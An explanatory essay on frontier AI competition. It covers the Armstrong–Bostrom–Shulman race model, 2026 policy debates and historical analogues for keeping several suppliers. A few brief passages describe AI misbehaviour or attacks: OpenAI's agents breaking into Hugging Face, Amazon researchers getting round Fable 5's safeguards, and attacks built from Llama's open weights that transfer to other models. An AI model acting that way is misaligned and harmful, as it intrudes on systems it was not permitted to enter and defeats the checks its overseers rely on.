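Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the worry about racing into a small mathematical model. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is

score = c − s

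and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. *µ* sets how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. When *µ* is 4, the strongest possible team's lead over the weakest is four times the most a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

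Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices that no team would want to change given what the others do. The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the gain is *εse*/*µ*. The cost is a higher risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway. Those are one in *n*, so the cost is *ε*/*n*. The two balance when

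s = µ / (en)

or at complete safety if that comes to more than 1. More teams make the race more dangerous here because a team that expects to win only one time in five has little to lose by being reckless.

Things change if each team knows its own capability *x* but not its rivals'. It then chooses

s = x / (en − e + 1)

again up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams gamble and strong ones take more care. If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap *Δ* between the top two teams matters, and the leader chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*. A leader with a close rival takes more risk, and with more teams the runner-up is usually closer.

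The table applies the researchers' formulas to an enmity of 0.5 and gives the chance of disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 4 | Five teams, µ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

Five teams are usually more dangerous than two, but not always. When capability matters a lot and no team knows how capable any team is, teams gain too little from cutting corners to do it. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can slightly reduce the danger, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team seldom beats four others.

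In this model, risk is never higher when teams know nothing about capability, including their own, than when they know something. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to hurry. The two middle columns show that whether it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the model's other parameters.

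Enmity matters as much as the number of teams. In the formula for ignorant teams, enmity (*e*) and the number of teams (*n*) appear only as a product, so with *µ* at 1, five teams with an enmity of 0.2 are as safe as two with an enmity of 0.5. A merger could therefore raise the risk if it leaves two blocs that hate each other. Six teams with an enmity of 0.3 have a 44 per cent chance of disaster, while two with an enmity of 1 have a 50 per cent chance.

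### How well does the model fit 2026?

The assumption that precautions slow developers down fits frontier AI well. OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at "a real competitive cost". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing view that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic have since both done so, if only for weeks, which suggests that the competitive pressure is real but weaker than this view implies.

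Some precautions also help a company compete. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, argues that customers already punish models that behave unpredictably, so making a model somewhat less powerful but more reliable is good business. That is probably true of faults that customers meet every week, but it is much less true of a rare catastrophe, which no customer will have seen before it happens.

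The assumption that only one company can win fits the AI industry poorly. So far, competitors have matched the leader's earlier capabilities within months, and several companies earn billions. The assumption would become more realistic if AI research sped up so much that the first company to automate it gained a permanent lead.

In the model, only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, when no developer had won. If any developer can have a serious accident, each additional developer raises the chance of one, even without a race. For example, if five developers each have an independent 2 per cent chance of a serious accident per year, the chance of at least one in a year is 9.6 per cent.

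The most doubtful assumption is that a team can eliminate all risk by going slowly enough. Under that assumption, a team with no competitors would never cause a disaster, which makes the case for a single developer look stronger than it is.

AI companies can see one another's public scores within hours of a release, and OpenAI has begun to publish its perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of the AI race, such openness is dangerous, but the teams can't make agreements. OpenAI wants the perplexity figures to be the basis of an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues suggested agreements as a way out of the race and warned that secrecy hinders trust. OpenAI complains that it doesn't know whether its rivals take comparable precautions. The race model can't show whether sharing that information would help, because its teams already work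 out what the others will choose.

### The case for many

A developer's own testers share its methods and blind spots. A single group of outside testers may not be enough either. Other outside testers had found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5, but AISI made progress towards one. A sole developer could still invite outside testers, but it would have less reason to, because customers couldn't leave for a rival that did.

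Competitors also copy each other's precautions. Amodei proposed in September that frontier companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and within a day Altman committed OpenAI to doing the same. Before any reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable, OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that the run is safe. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that Altman hopes other laboratories will build on this.

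Amodei describes one way responsible practices spread, which requires there to be several companies. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this works but objects that Anthropic also pushes its rivals to build superintelligence sooner, and that its own standards are still far too low. He adds that a company could set an example from second place.

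Having several suppliers also gives customers alternatives, as the Pentagon had when it dropped Claude, and makes it harder for one company's leaders to use AI to seize power. Altman treats such a seizure of power as a danger as serious as losing control of AI. He wants no single laboratory or country to gain outsized power, and he has an obvious interest in saying so, because OpenAI would be one of the suppliers.

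### One Western project or several?

The most extreme way to have fewer developers would be to merge all Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) thought that this would probably require heavy US government involvement. A single project could pool resources and would give thieves fewer ways in, but it would concentrate power and might limit innovation.

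The effect of merging frontier developers on racing is harder to predict. A merger would probably reduce racing among Western companies, but the United States would still be racing China. If the merged project moved faster, it might widen the US lead enough for its developers to feel able to slow down. But China might speed up in response, which would erase the extra lead. If the project were slower and more bureaucratic, the lead might shrink, and its developers might feel less able to slow down.

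Merging three companies into one would add little security if the government could protect all three nearly as well. The merged project might also employ as many people as the separate companies did, so there might be just as many potential spies.

Hadshar and Davidson concluded that it was very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad, but tentatively guessed it would be bad because it would concentrate power. They recommended improving whichever arrangement emerges rather than pushing for a merger. Forethought published the piece and labels it a rough research note. Hadshar and Davidson could not have known how close the leading companies would be in 2026. Their guess still looks reasonable, since a government that can order a boycott of one AI company over a contract dispute might misuse a monopoly.

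### The summer's two letters

The argument moved from research notes to politics in July 2026. On 24 July Microsoft published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that 235 companies had signed it by early August. Nvidia, Amazon, Google and Meta signed, and OpenAI joined somewhat later, but Anthropic did not sign. The signatories argue that a few closed models would be single points of failure, and that open weights let more people find flaws and let customers keep what they build. They want the government to fund access to compute and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

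Most of them would earn money from this. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs an open model, the cloud companies rent out the hardware, and the start-ups can adapt a strong model without paying to pretrain one. The letter also defends distillation as a normal technique while condemning "unlawful efforts" to extract value from closed models. By then, the US government had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, which Moonshot denies, according to TechRadar.

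The signatories concede the main objection to open weights, that nobody can recall them after release. They answer that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that rules penalising open models at home would let other countries take the lead in them. The argument about defenders is fairly strong for ordinary software flaws but weaker for biological weapons, where giving defenders a better model doesn't cancel out the danger of giving attackers one. Several signatories, including OpenAI and Google, keep their own best models closed.

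Four days later, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures by the time thezvi reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not ask for a pause. Their reason was that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone, as in the racing model.

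Apart from safety, a shared limit would bring the signatories' employers some financial benefit. If a model stays competitive for nine months instead of six, its owner has three more months to earn back the cost of training it. But the employers would also give up the chance to pull ahead, and companies that are behind would have time to catch up.

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* points out that the same laboratories had championed openness only days earlier. Supporting both openness and a slowdown is consistent if open models stay behind the frontier, but the two goals conflict in a long pause. Open-weight models trail by three or four months, so a longer halt at the frontier would let them catch up unless it covered them too. Catching up might take more than three or four months, because they would have less new work to copy.

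### Amodei's outline and the charge of capture

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the law Amodei outlined in his essay of 30 November. It would apply only to frontier companies, which would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and report serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use. Evaluators would work inside the companies, much as supervisors do at banks.

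The fourth element is a speed limit that would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Finally, the agency would set capability thresholds that a company could pass only if its safety had improved to match. Amodei gives no values for these thresholds. He still opposes a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to develop more capable AI first.

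Sacks calls the plan "regulatory capture". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that the requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces a broader attack he made earlier, in September. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the frontier, so they could slow down without anyone's permission, and that they should stop asking for an exemption from competition law to "form a cartel".

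Both men have interests in this debate. Anthropic went public eleven days before the essay appeared, and Amodei wants tighter controls on chips for China, which would hold back some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors. Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, which invests in start-ups, and start-ups would benefit from lighter rules.

The fixed-cost argument is arithmetically correct. If audits and resident evaluators cost $50 million a year, that would be about 0.15 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at its early 2026 rate, and nearly half of Z.ai's 2025 revenue. But a start-up below the threshold would pay nothing, and for one that spent $1 billion training a frontier model, the requirements would add 5 per cent to that cost. The strength of the regulatory capture objection therefore depends mostly on where Congress sets the threshold. That is hard to decide, because a business that fine-tunes a powerful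 open-weight model could fall on either side. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about these models because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards.

Other parts of the outline are an odd choice for a company trying to protect its lead. The waiting period would most hurt companies whose internal models speed up research the most, and the best evidence of such a speed-up comes from Anthropic. In September, Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) criticized Amodei's first essay for omitting product liability, which would cost Anthropic more than audits. The November essay says that complying with the law should not protect a company from being sued, and that states should be free to set stricter rules.

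Sacks has a stronger argument about evaluators. He says METR, which Amodei named as a suitable one, is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Even if METR's work is sound, a company shouldn't choose its own inspector. The November outline partly addresses this problem by having government or licensed outsiders do the testing.

He also has a point that companies don't need permission to slow down, since OpenAI and Anthropic did so unilaterally. Altman agrees that companies can start without new laws or an exemption from competition law. But a voluntary delay lasts only as long as the companies can bear its consequences, and it doesn't bind Meta or SpaceXAI. Critics on the left think Amodei's law would do too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", whoever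 builds it.

### What the answer depends on

The answer depends largely on how hard alignment is, meaning how hard it is to make an AI system reliably do what people intend. Amodei thinks the risk depends mostly on how carefully companies work. If he is right, fewer developers with more time would be safer, and so would five developers under a common speed limit. thezvi says the essay doesn't explain why Amodei believes this. If nobody yet knows how to align much stronger systems, even a careful monopolist would fail. A single developer would be easier to stop, because that would take only one decision, but several independent teams would be more likely to notice that the accepted method doesn't work.

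The ease of stealing weights matters too, because each successful theft adds an unvetted developer. Diario TI reports that Anthropic recently found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Many were presumably minor, but even a company with excellent tools for finding flaws had apparently left a lot of them open. A thief who took a released model would be only about three months ahead of the best open-weight model. An unreleased model would put the thief further ahead, so the number of places to guard matters more the longer companies keep their best work in-house.

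Even a small group of developers may be hard to inspect. Nat Purser, of a research institute that favours compulsory audits, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). According to thezvi, the companies have given evaluators some access but not the full access the companies promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy a Californian law and keeps another for its own use. An inspector of five companies can at least compare them and ask why one skipped a test that the others ran. With a single national project, the inspector would have no such comparison and would probably work for the government that ran it.

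## Which rules spread access, and have they worked in other industries?

A government that wants more than one supplier of frontier AI can use its contracts, data and competition laws to get them. The United States has changed the number of firms in an industry this way before, though not always on purpose. It let defence contractors merge until few were left, helped a start-up build rockets, and made a telephone monopoly license its patents for free.

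### Defence contractors after the Cold War

When US defence budgets shrank in the 1990s, the big contractors bought one another. The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) records that the number of aerospace and defence prime contractors, the companies that deal directly with the Pentagon, fell from 51 to 5. The number of American tactical missile suppliers fell from 13 in 1990 to 3 in 1998. A company that lost a bid might wait years for the next programme, and many couldn't afford to keep their designers that long.

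Weapons prices seem not to have risen much as a result. In *The Impact of Industry Consolidation on Government Procurement*, Carril and Duggan (2018) found that concentration led the Pentagon to award more money without competition or after a single bid, and to use more cost-plus contracts, under which the government pays whatever the work costs plus a profit. But they found no evidence that large weapon systems became significantly more expensive, and inferred that the Pentagon kept prices down because it was often the only buyer. The fall from 51 to 5 also overstates the change. The five largest contractors' share of contract dollars rose from 21.7 per cent in 1990 to 31.3 per cent in 2000, according to NBER's *DoD Contractor Mergers Upped Use of No-Bid, Cost-Plus Deals* (2018).

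The Pentagon has far less power over AI developers than over missile makers. Its 2025 agreement with Anthropic was worth at most about 0.3 per cent of the company's revenue, so a threat to buy elsewhere won't force prices down. Anthropic also survived losing the Pentagon's business, which might have ruined a missile maker.

### A new entrant in space launch

Rocket makers consolidated too. The Department of Defense counted six American suppliers of expendable rockets in 1990 and only two by 1998. NASA then helped create a competitor. From 2005 it set aside $500 million for companies to develop spacecraft that could carry cargo to the International Space Station. *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services* (Hackler, 2014), NASA's history of the programme, reports that the agency chose SpaceX and Rocketplane Kistler in August 2006. It dropped Rocketplane Kistler 14 months later, when the company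 failed to raise enough private money, and replaced it with Orbital Sciences. SpaceX's capsule reached the station in May 2012 and Orbital's in September 2013.

NASA also promised to be a customer. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Commercial Resupply Services to the International Space Station* values NASA's first cargo contracts with the two companies at $5.9 billion for 31 missions. That is nearly 12 times the development fund, so the orders probably mattered at least as much as the grants. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said that without NASA the company would be "limping instead of running".

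The entrant, SpaceX, then took over most of the market. It made 95 per cent of the 145 US launches in 2024, according to Payload's *The State of Launch 2025* (2025). Many of those carried its own Starlink satellites, so the figure overstates its share of launches for other customers. But Guenther (2025), describing a PPI report that warns the US rocket launch market is heading towards a monopoly, notes that SpaceX also flew about two thirds of NASA's orbital missions.

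The US Space Force now pays to keep other launch companies available. In April 2025 it signed contracts with SpaceX, Blue Origin and United Launch Alliance (ULA). New Space Economy puts the programme at about 54 missions and $13.7 billion. For the 2026 financial year, the Space Force gave five missions to SpaceX, two to ULA and none to Blue Origin. Payload's *SpaceX Wins the Bulk of Space Force’s 2026 Launch Contracts* values SpaceX's five at $714 million and ULA's two at $428 million. If SpaceX had flown all seven at its average price, they would have cost about $1 billion instead of $1.14 billion. The missions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the Space Force paid around 14 per cent extra to have a second supplier.

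Even three suppliers can share a weak point. After a Blue Origin rocket exploded in 2026, Washington Technology's *Blue Origin rocket explosion shows ‘fragility’ of national-security launch plans* (2026) pointed to the shortage of launch pads and the military's reliance on two bases, one in Florida and one in California. A hurricane in Florida could disrupt any supplier's launches from there.

NASA's method would be much more expensive in frontier AI. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic would spend $500 million on compute and infrastructure in less than five days. A government can more easily offer a newcomer orders, as NASA did with SpaceX, but it can't assume the newcomer will stay small. SpaceX is now one of the five American AI developers with the most compute.

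### Bell's patents

In 1949 the US government sued to break up the Bell System, which ran nearly all of the country's long-distance telephone lines. Bell's operating companies bought all their equipment from its own manufacturer, Western Electric, so other manufacturers had hardly anyone to sell to. The Department of Defense lobbied hard against a break-up because it considered Bell vital to national defence. The 1956 settlement kept Bell whole but required it to license all 7,820 of its existing patents free of charge and keep out of other industries.

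Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured how much other inventors built on Bell's patents. New patents cite the earlier ones they build on, so the economists compared citations of Bell's patents with citations of similar patents that Bell didn't own. The two groups followed the same trend before 1956. In the 2017 working paper, the economists estimate that the decree raised other companies' citations of Bell's patents by 17 per cent over five years, or about 1,000 citations. The rise was 32 per cent among start-ups and individual inventors, but only about 6 per cent among large, old companies.

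All of this happened outside telecommunications. Bell's operating companies refused to connect telephones that Western Electric hadn't made, so a competitor could use the patents to make a telephone but couldn't sell it. The economists conclude that compulsory licensing doesn't open a market if the dominant company still controls access to customers.

The decree would be hard to copy for AI. Patents are already public, so Bell only had to let others use its patents for free. A frontier developer's advantage is in weights, data and methods that it keeps secret, and a regulator couldn't undo a forced disclosure. Bell also earned a regulated return on investment, which probably explains why it cut its own research so little. An AI developer that expected to give away its next model might spend much less on it. The finding about customers seems easier to apply, because an AI start-up that got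 the technology for free would still need a cloud platform to sell through or clearance for secure networks.

### Seven proposals

| Rule | What it spreads | Who had tried it by late 2026 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers for each task | Orders | The Pentagon | Connecting and testing every system |
| Published vetting criteria, with an appeal | Clearance and early access | Anthropic publishes criteria; US courts hear some appeals | Officials' time, slower decisions |
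| Equal terms for government data | Training material | The EU, for open public data | More recipients to watch |
| Public or open-weight models trained on the data | Finished models | The US, with Genesis-Science-1 | Training, then regular replacement |
| Portability and exit tests | The ability to leave | The US, UK and EU, mostly without the tests | Doing some work twice |
| Competition law on cloud partnerships | Compute and routes to customers | US and UK authorities, mainly through inquiries | Less money for developers |
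| Regulation as a utility | Use on fair terms | Apparently nobody, for frontier models | A regulator that understands the costs |

Most of these rules would help people use frontier AI. Only the rules on data and cloud partnerships could do much to help a company build it, and that company would still need chips. Public programmes supply only a tiny fraction of the chips that the leading companies have.

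### Several suppliers for each task

In February 2026 Claude was the only model on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). In Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026), Oracle executive Rand Waldron says the Pentagon wants to replace Anthropic "with four model providers". He expects different models to suit different jobs, such as writing code or managing supplies.

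Software can make it easier to use several models. In *Beyond Monoliths*, Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) propose a "router" that sends each request to the model most likely to handle it well, based on ratings from separate "judge" models. Most of the team work for Martian, a company that builds routers. A router could move an agency's work to another supplier within seconds, but if the router itself fails, the agency may lose access to all its models at once.

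Agencies can also go back to relying on one supplier. In October 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) planned a six-month contract for Claude without inviting other bids, to keep the service going when its $1 deal ended. FedScoop's *HHS sole-source award to Anthropic continues to raise questions* reports the objections of two procurement lawyers. Jessica Tillipman called the reasoning circular because it amounted to saying that only Anthropic sells Claude. David Timm pointed out that HHS had managed to "muddle through" after switching Claude off earlier in the year, following President Trump's ban. HHS may have thought Claude was better, but it could then have stated its needs and let Anthropic win an open competition.

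### When is a second supplier worth 15 per cent more?

Suppose an agency can buy AI from one supplier for $10 million a year or from two for $11.5 million. The second supplier is worth the extra $1.5 million if

p × L × (1 − r) > 1.5

Here *p* is the chance of losing a sole supplier in a given year, and *L* is the cost of that loss in millions of dollars. *r* is the share of that cost the agency would bear even with a second supplier, because switching takes time or both suppliers fail together.

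The events of June 2026 give an idea of *L*. The Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with its order, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), and customers lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for almost three weeks. Suppose each day without any AI costs the agency $1 million. The table shows the minimum yearly chance of a loss that would justify the second supplier.

| What the agency loses | Cost | Chance needed if the second supplier prevents all the cost | Chance needed if it prevents half |
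|---|---|---|---|
| The newest model for 19 days, while an older one does 80% of the work | $3.8 million | 39% | 79% |
| All its AI for 19 days | $19 million | 8% | 16% |
| All its AI for 180 days | $180 million | 0.8% | 1.7% |

The June suspension was closest to the first row. Greenberg Traurig's *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. An agency that could manage with one of those wouldn't pay 15 per cent extra for protection against another such suspension, but one that couldn't find a substitute for six months should pay it even if it expects to lose its supplier less than once a century.

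The yearly chance of losing a supplier is mostly a guess. Four developers had Pentagon agreements from July 2025, and by December 2026 the Pentagon had excluded one. That is one loss in about five supplier-years, or 20 per cent a year. At that rate, the second supplier pays for itself if it saves at least $7.5 million per loss. One case is very little evidence, and the Pentagon caused this loss itself. A hospital that never quarrels with its supplier has a smaller risk, though it couldn't have prevented the June order.

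A standby supplier might cost much less than 15 per cent. The government's current ChatGPT deal has no minimum purchase, so an agency could connect ChatGPT, test it and then hardly use it. If this standby costs $500,000 a year and works perfectly, a 2.6 per cent chance of losing all AI for 19 days is enough to justify it.

The choice of second supplier affects *r*, because models from different developers can fail on the same tasks and two American developers are subject to the same government. An open-weight model on the agency's own hardware would be weaker, but nobody in Washington could switch it off. In Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute calls this "a big advantage to open models".

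### Published criteria and a right of appeal

If a gatekeeper publishes its requirements, a company can work out what it needs before it spends money on an application. If an appeal body can also review the gatekeeper's decisions, the gatekeeper needs reasons it can defend. The Space Force is fairly good at publishing its requirements. A company that wanted the hardest launches had to show that its rocket could reach specified orbits. Space Systems Command added new companies for less demanding missions in 2026.

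The June order on Anthropic's models had neither safeguard. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the government didn't publish it. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* traces the order to Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and whose chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials. Anthropic replied that the same method worked on models that had been on sale for months. Amazon, which also competes with Anthropic, may well have acted responsibly, but without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether officials would have treated another company's model the same way.

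An appeal is useful only if it is quick. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic's appeal against the Pentagon's designation took more than six months. For urgent orders, a small panel with security clearances could rule within a week while the model stays offline. This would cost little, but officials could still avoid it by calling the order a voluntary request.

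Published criteria can still be unfair. Requiring three years of government work would shut out every new firm, however secure its systems, so the criteria need to test what a company can do and, where possible, exclude its history.

### Sharing data without spreading the danger

Equal terms would require an agency to offer the same data licence to every company that meets its security conditions. EU law already forbids most exclusive deals over open public data, but the Genesis Mission leaves the terms to individual agreements. Bell's case suggests that newcomers can gain most when everyone gets the same technology. However, the companies with the most chips would gain most from government records, whereas an inventor in 1956 needed only a modest workshop to use a transistor patent.

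Each additional company that receives the data could also leak it. If each independently has a 2 per cent chance of a leak per year, the yearly chance of at least one leak is 2 per cent with one company and 33 per cent with twenty. The higher risk may be acceptable for data from fusion experiments, but it would be reckless for research on making a virus spread more easily, because one leak could do enormous harm that no agency could undo.

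For data between these extremes, the agency could have companies bring their models to a secure data centre, as in the Pentagon's plan. The agency would have to pay for the computers and staff, and before each model left, somebody would need to check what it had learned.

A public or open-weight model, such as Genesis-Science-1, spares small companies the cost of training their own, but the agency needs a budget for the model's successors. The agency should also test the model without safeguards before releasing it, because users can remove them.

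Attackers can use one model's open weights to get past the safeguards of other companies' models. Vipra and Korinek cite Zou and colleagues (2023), who used the published weights of Meta's Llama to devise attacks that also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. So an agency that tests only what its own model can do may underestimate the risk of publishing the weights.

### Making it possible to leave

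Portability rules require a supplier to hand over a customer's data in a form competitors can use. Vipra and Korinek use Open Banking as their model, which lets customers connect accounts and services from different banks. They warn against letting any market leader control the system that connects the suppliers.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has focused on the cost of leaving a cloud company. On 31 March 2026 it published voluntary commitments from Amazon and Microsoft to cut egress fees, which customers pay to move data out, and to make their services work better with others. According to The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*, Amazon extended free transfers to British customers who switch only some services. Microsoft, which had already dropped the fees for customers who leave, extended the waiver to transfers over its own network.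 The EU's Data Act goes further and is due to ban switching charges from January 2027.

An exit test would show whether the work can continue elsewhere, which free transfers don't. Once a year, an agency could run a normal week's work on another supplier's model and record what breaks. With usage-based prices, that would add about 2 per cent to the AI bill, plus staff time. HHS went through an unplanned version of this in 2026 and coped, but in October it still argued that it needed Claude for continuity. A test result is only useful if somebody has to consider it at the next renewal.

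Agencies should also settle their rights before they choose a supplier, because the winner has little reason to make concessions afterwards. The Department of Defense found that contractors had used intellectual property to lock it in, and decided to work out its long-term needs while companies were still competing for the contract.

### Competition law and the cloud companies

A competition authority could stop cloud companies from demanding exclusivity from the AI developers they fund, or from using a developer's confidential information to compete with it. It could also bar them from investing in developers at all. Vipra and Korinek mention this option, and suggest splitting companies by function as a last resort.

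The US Federal Trade Commission has studied these partnerships without ruling on them. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) went a little further, but slowly, with an inquiry into the whole cloud market that began in October 2023. In July 2025 the inquiry recommended investigations that could have given Microsoft and Amazon "strategic market status" in the cloud, according to the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* page. That status would have let the CMA write binding rules for each company. The CMA's board instead accepted voluntary commitments and announced an investigation of Microsoft's business software, which doesn't cover Amazon. Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter* lists the government's wish for growth and the speed of technical change among the reasons for the board's decision.

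After nearly two and a half years, the inquiry had produced promises that the CMA can't enforce. By then, Microsoft had given up much of its exclusive hold on OpenAI's computing contracts. When a regulator is slow, the problem may have moved elsewhere by the time it acts.

A ban on investment would be riskier, because without the cloud companies' money, OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to leave the field to Google and Meta. Narrower rules against exclusivity and the misuse of information would carry less of this risk. Bell's case suggests that they may not be enough if a cloud company can still favour its own models when it sells to customers.

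### AI as a public utility

Vipra and Korinek also suggest that governments may need to regulate the leading developers like electricity companies, with limits on prices, minimum standards of reliability and a duty to treat similar customers alike. These rules would be meant to stop the developers from abusing their position, on the assumption that few companies will build frontier models.

Price limits look the least promising. To set one, a regulator has to know what a service costs to provide, and Vipra and Korinek expect AI costs to change too quickly for that. Mozilla's figures for models of GPT-4's class imply that prices fell to roughly a third of their level each year, so a cap that was right when set would be about three times too high a year later. If the regulator set the cap too low, the developer might spend less on research or safety.

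Equal treatment is more practical, although a developer must still be able to refuse a customer who might use the model to attack a hospital. The rule could require developers to offer the same terms to every customer who passes the same checks. That would help a small security firm that now waits while its larger competitors build Mythos into their products.

Bell was a regulated utility when it refused to connect other companies' telephones, so regulating a company's returns doesn't by itself keep a market open. A duty to provide reliable service is also limited, because the government can order a developer to cut customers off.
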